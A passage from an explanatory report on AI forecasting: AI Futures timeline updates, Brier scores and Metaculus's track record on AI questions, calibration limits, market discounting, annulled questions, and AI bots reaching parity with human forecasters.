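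The result depends heavily on the current speedup, which nobody can measure well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study. Combining that figure with his other estimates gives 44 months, which moves the date to spring 2030. The doubling time is uncertain too. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of only about two months. But Kokotajlo thought employees probably overestimated how much AI helped them.

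The AI Futures forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. A Metaculus forecaster has to allow for new laws, company pauses and anything else that might delay a system, so AI Futures should give an earlier date even if both expect the same technical progress.

The group has since become more confident that automated research is close. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the November update, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

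They changed their minds mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. But he thought they should have made many of these updates months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace.

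## How accurate the forecasts have been and what limits them

Most long-range forecasts about AI can't be scored yet because the events they concern haven't happened. The evidence on accuracy comes from AI questions that platforms have already resolved, many of which have little to do with programming or research.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower scores are better. In July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that an AI system would win that summer's Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament. An AI did win, so the forecast scores (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72. If a person had won, it would have scored (0.15 − 0)² = 0.02. The bad score doesn't prove that 15% was a mistake,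 since events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven.

The average Brier score over many questions is more informative than the score on one. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33. Even an ideal forecaster can't average zero on uncertain questions. If an event has a 70% chance, answering 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

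### Metaculus's record on AI

Two analyses from 2023 reached different conclusions about Metaculus's AI forecasts. Metaculus's own analysis covered every resolved question in its four AI categories. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an independent analysis of data from March 2023, used a single category, in which 50 of 199 questions had resolved. Its Brier score calculations covered 33 AI questions.

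| Analysis | Settled questions | Community prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, yes or no | 64 | 0.207 | 0.25 (always 50%) |
| Metaculus, dates and numbers | 88 | 0.096 | 0.172 (equal probability across the range) |
| *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, yes or no | 33 | 0.230 | 0.232 (always 36.5%) |

The independent analysis concluded that the AI forecasts were close to random. It cited a score of 0.237 for AI questions from Metaculus's track-record page, compared with 0.126 for all topics. Metaculus replied that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions and that a score of 0.207 was clearly better than chance.

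Metaculus is right that the larger set is better evidence, but always answering 50% is an easy rule to beat. In the independent analysis, 36.5% of the yes-or-no AI questions ended in Yes, and always answering 36.5% would have matched the community's score. Nobody could have known that percentage in advance, but someone who knew only that about 30% of Metaculus questions end in Yes, and always answered 30%, would have scored 0.236 on that set, almost as good as the community's 0.230.

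The result for dates and numbers is more encouraging, and most of the long-range coding questions ask for a date. The score treats a date forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions ("by March 2027?", "by April 2027?") and averages their Brier scores. Metaculus calculated a less than 0.1% chance that luck alone would have brought the community's score down to the baseline. But that baseline is also weak, because on a question with a sixty-year range it gives the last decade as much probability as the first.

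Neither analysis is mainly about coding, because the AI categories also include questions on company funding, new laws and export bans. Metaculus warned that a good record across these categories doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question. There was also hardly any long-range record on any subject, since in 2023 only eight yes-or-no questions had forecasts from five years before they resolved.

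Metaculus says on its jobs hub that events it gives a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time. That claim covers all topics on the site, and Metaculus acknowledges that the hub's questions cover longer time spans than the site's average.

### Too few answers on coding and research

Only a few of the questions on coding and AI research have been resolved. Metaculus has resolved its oldest coding question and the one on Codeforces contests. Manifold creators have resolved questions about entry-level coders, engineers' unemployment and engineers' finances, and Kalshi has done the same for papers with an AI author.

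Even these few have no single obvious score. The entry-level-coder market, which resolved No, scores 0.06 at its December 2025 price of 25% but 0.52 at its April 2025 price of 72%. The difference is legitimate, since traders had learned more by December, but an analyst could make the market look good or bad by choosing the date.

A small set can't show whether forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they put at 70% happen 70% of the time. Each question gives only one Yes or No, so telling a sound 70% from one that should have been 60% takes many questions, as Bosse and colleagues point out. Suppose someone forecasts 70% on a set of independent questions:

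| Result | If the true chance is 70% | If the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer Yes answers out of 10 | 35% likely | 62% likely |
| 65 or fewer Yes answers out of 100 | 16% likely | 87% likely |

Six Yes answers out of ten would not be surprising for either forecaster. A hundred questions would be enough to begin to tell the two apart, but there are far fewer than that on coding. Metaculus had a similar problem with its 64 AI questions. In its simulation, even a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

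Questions about AI aren't independent, which weakens the evidence on forecasters' accuracy. One unexpectedly good model can settle questions on contests, benchmarks and software projects within a few months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It cites the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of that year. Some experts consulted for the article thought these underestimates could be one big correlated error rather than many separate ones, in which case forecasters may do better later without changing their methods.

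Others suspected that the forecasting methods were at fault. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which works badly if AI is improving faster than any earlier technology. The coding questions don't all fit this explanation. Metaculus forecasters expected programs that write programs to arrive later than they did, but Manifold's traders were too optimistic about an AI entry-level coder for most of 2025.

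### Waiting years for a reward

Astral Codex Ten notes that gamblers don't want to wait fifty years to be paid, and researchers don't want to wait that long for results. On a play-money market, the delay can distort the price even if every trader agrees on the probability.

Suppose a market will resolve in ten years, everyone believes Yes is 90% likely, and traders can earn 5% a year by betting on other markets.

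1. Over ten years, mana used elsewhere would grow by a factor of 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63.
2. A YES share has an expected payout of 0.90 mana, so it is worth buying only below 0.90/1.63, or 0.55.
3. A NO share has an expected payout of 0.10 mana, so it is worth buying only below 0.10/1.63, or 0.06. That requires a YES price above 94%.

Nobody has a reason to trade at any price from 55% to 94%, so the price could stay where the last careless bet left it. A reader might then take 60% as the crowd's opinion when everyone thinks the probability is 90%.

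Paying interest on open bets would shrink this gap, and a rate of 5% a year would remove it. Manifold has instead offered loans, which give traders part of their stake back before a market resolves so that they can bet it again. Loans reduce the cost of waiting, but they can't attract traders to a market that nobody is watching. In 2026, traders left a likely 28% profit unclaimed in the market on senior machine-learning engineers.

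Metaculus forecasters don't tie up money, so the main problem is that they forget to update old forecasts. Recency weighting and automatic withdrawal reduce their influence. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that the community prediction has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. This is good evidence for combining forecasts but doesn't show how much the weighting improves accuracy.

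Newer forecasts aren't always more accurate either. The independent analysis found that questions whose forecasts moved more in the second half of their lifetimes tended to have worse scores, with a correlation of 0.26 across all topics. This is most likely because hard questions produce both large swings and large errors.

### Small crowds with similar views

Many of the coding and research questions have fewer than a hundred forecasters, and some have fewer than ten. A larger crowd would probably not help much. In the independent analysis, questions with more forecasters had slightly better scores across all topics (a correlation of −0.08). Among AI questions, those with more forecasters had slightly worse scores, but the correlation of 0.07 was too weak to distinguish from chance.

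Averaging more people's forecasts cancels out individual errors but not shared ones. If a hundred people each make an independent error of about 20 percentage points, their average will typically be off by about two points. If they all overestimate by 15 points because they trust the same misleading benchmark, their average will be off by about 15, no matter how many people join.

The "Metaculus Prediction" gave more weight to forecasters with good records and pushed the combined probability away from 50%, on the theory that crowds are underconfident. On the 64 yes-or-no AI questions, it scored 0.182, better than the community's 0.207 (lower is better). On the 88 questions about dates and numbers, it did slightly worse, at 0.103 against 0.096. One of the analysts explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst AI questions, and pushing the forecasts further made those errors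 larger.

Paying skilled forecasters is another remedy. Pro Forecasters have done very well on questions that resolve within months, but nobody knows how well they forecast a decade ahead. Recruiting subject experts instead might not help. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on subjects including AI, climate change and nuclear war. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

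### Annulled questions and the scored record

Professional question writers can't avoid having some questions annulled. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions (9%) in its early 2026 bot tournament, although all of them concerned events only weeks or months away. The site's historical rate is about 8%.

Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch had AI agents write 1,499 questions and estimated that 3.9% would need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). They based the estimate on a sample of 100 questions checked by a person, three of which were unusable. It is therefore uncertain whether the AI-written questions needed annulling less often than Metaculus's. One of the three was unusable because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection, which could also happen to a question based on official job counts.

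Disagreement about how a question resolved is more common than annulment. When three AI agents resolved the full set, they failed to agree on 131 questions, about 9%. Some of these disagreements were the agents' mistakes, but the researchers had already discarded any question that didn't look certain to be resolvable, so the rate for loosely worded questions about AI programmers is probably higher.

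These cancellations bias the record because annulled questions earn no score. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, for example, plots Brier scores only for "non-ambiguously resolved" questions. The published record therefore measures how well people forecast clear questions, but a reader may want to use it to judge an unclear one. An open question can also be annulled. If forecasters put 70% on Yes and there is a 20% chance of annulment, the chance of an official Yes is only about 56%.

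Metaculus annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?*, which had 185 forecasters and a median forecast of August 2032. An AI won the Metaculus Cup six years before that date. One tournament win might not have met the question's criteria, but if it had, the forecast would have been among the site's more conspicuous misses on AI. Because they were annulled, neither this question nor the one on 50,000-line programs counts toward the site's accuracy record.

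Date questions are also biased because the milestones that arrive early resolve first, even when nobody cancels any questions. Suppose forecasters give ten milestones a median date of 2030, and five arrive earlier and five later, as they should. In 2028, only questions that resolved early will have answers, so the forecasters will look too cautious. The 2021 resolution of the oldest coding question is therefore weak evidence that forecasters are too cautious.

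### AI forecasters join the crowd

The Cup win was part of a rapid change in 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake its community by April 2026 and its Pros by mid-2027. It tests this by comparing the combined forecasts of ten leading bots with those of ten Pros. On a question that ends in Yes, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

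In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average score against the Pros was about −20, equivalent to saying 65.5% when the Pros say 80%. In spring 2026, it was −1.25, equivalent to saying 79%. That average covered 99 questions and had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so Metaculus couldn't tell which team was more accurate. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still scored higher than every bot.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result on its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench as a mix of questions from sites such as Manifold and Metaculus and questions generated from databases. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all came from 2024, so the AI systems were compared with a fixed baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection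 is sound because people now have AI to help them too.

The questions taken from markets also come with the market's current price, and an AI that just repeats this price will do fairly well. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entrants scored worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either. An AI can therefore look as good as top human forecasters on these questions without adding any information beyond the market price.

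AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a live contest, on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest's four-month horizon was too short to test forecasts over years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI-forecasting company Preseen, had already compared tournament results like these to exhibition matches.

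A crowd forecast may no longer consist of separate human judgments. Top human forecasters use AI for research, and AI use is also surging on Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If 200 forecasters all consult the same chatbot, they may provide far less independent information than 200 forecasters did in 2020.

Metaculus has evidence that a large group of bots doesn't forecast much better than a few good ones. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse as they added weaker bots. Among the outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey, the top ten all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, so a blind spot in those models could affect all ten.

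AI could update forecasts on questions that people have abandoned. Astral Codex Ten bought a researched forecast from FutureSearch for $8 and received it in five minutes, so a platform could afford these updates. The new forecasts might still be inaccurate, because AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking an AI to assume a fast-progress view doesn't help, because it just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the view implies.
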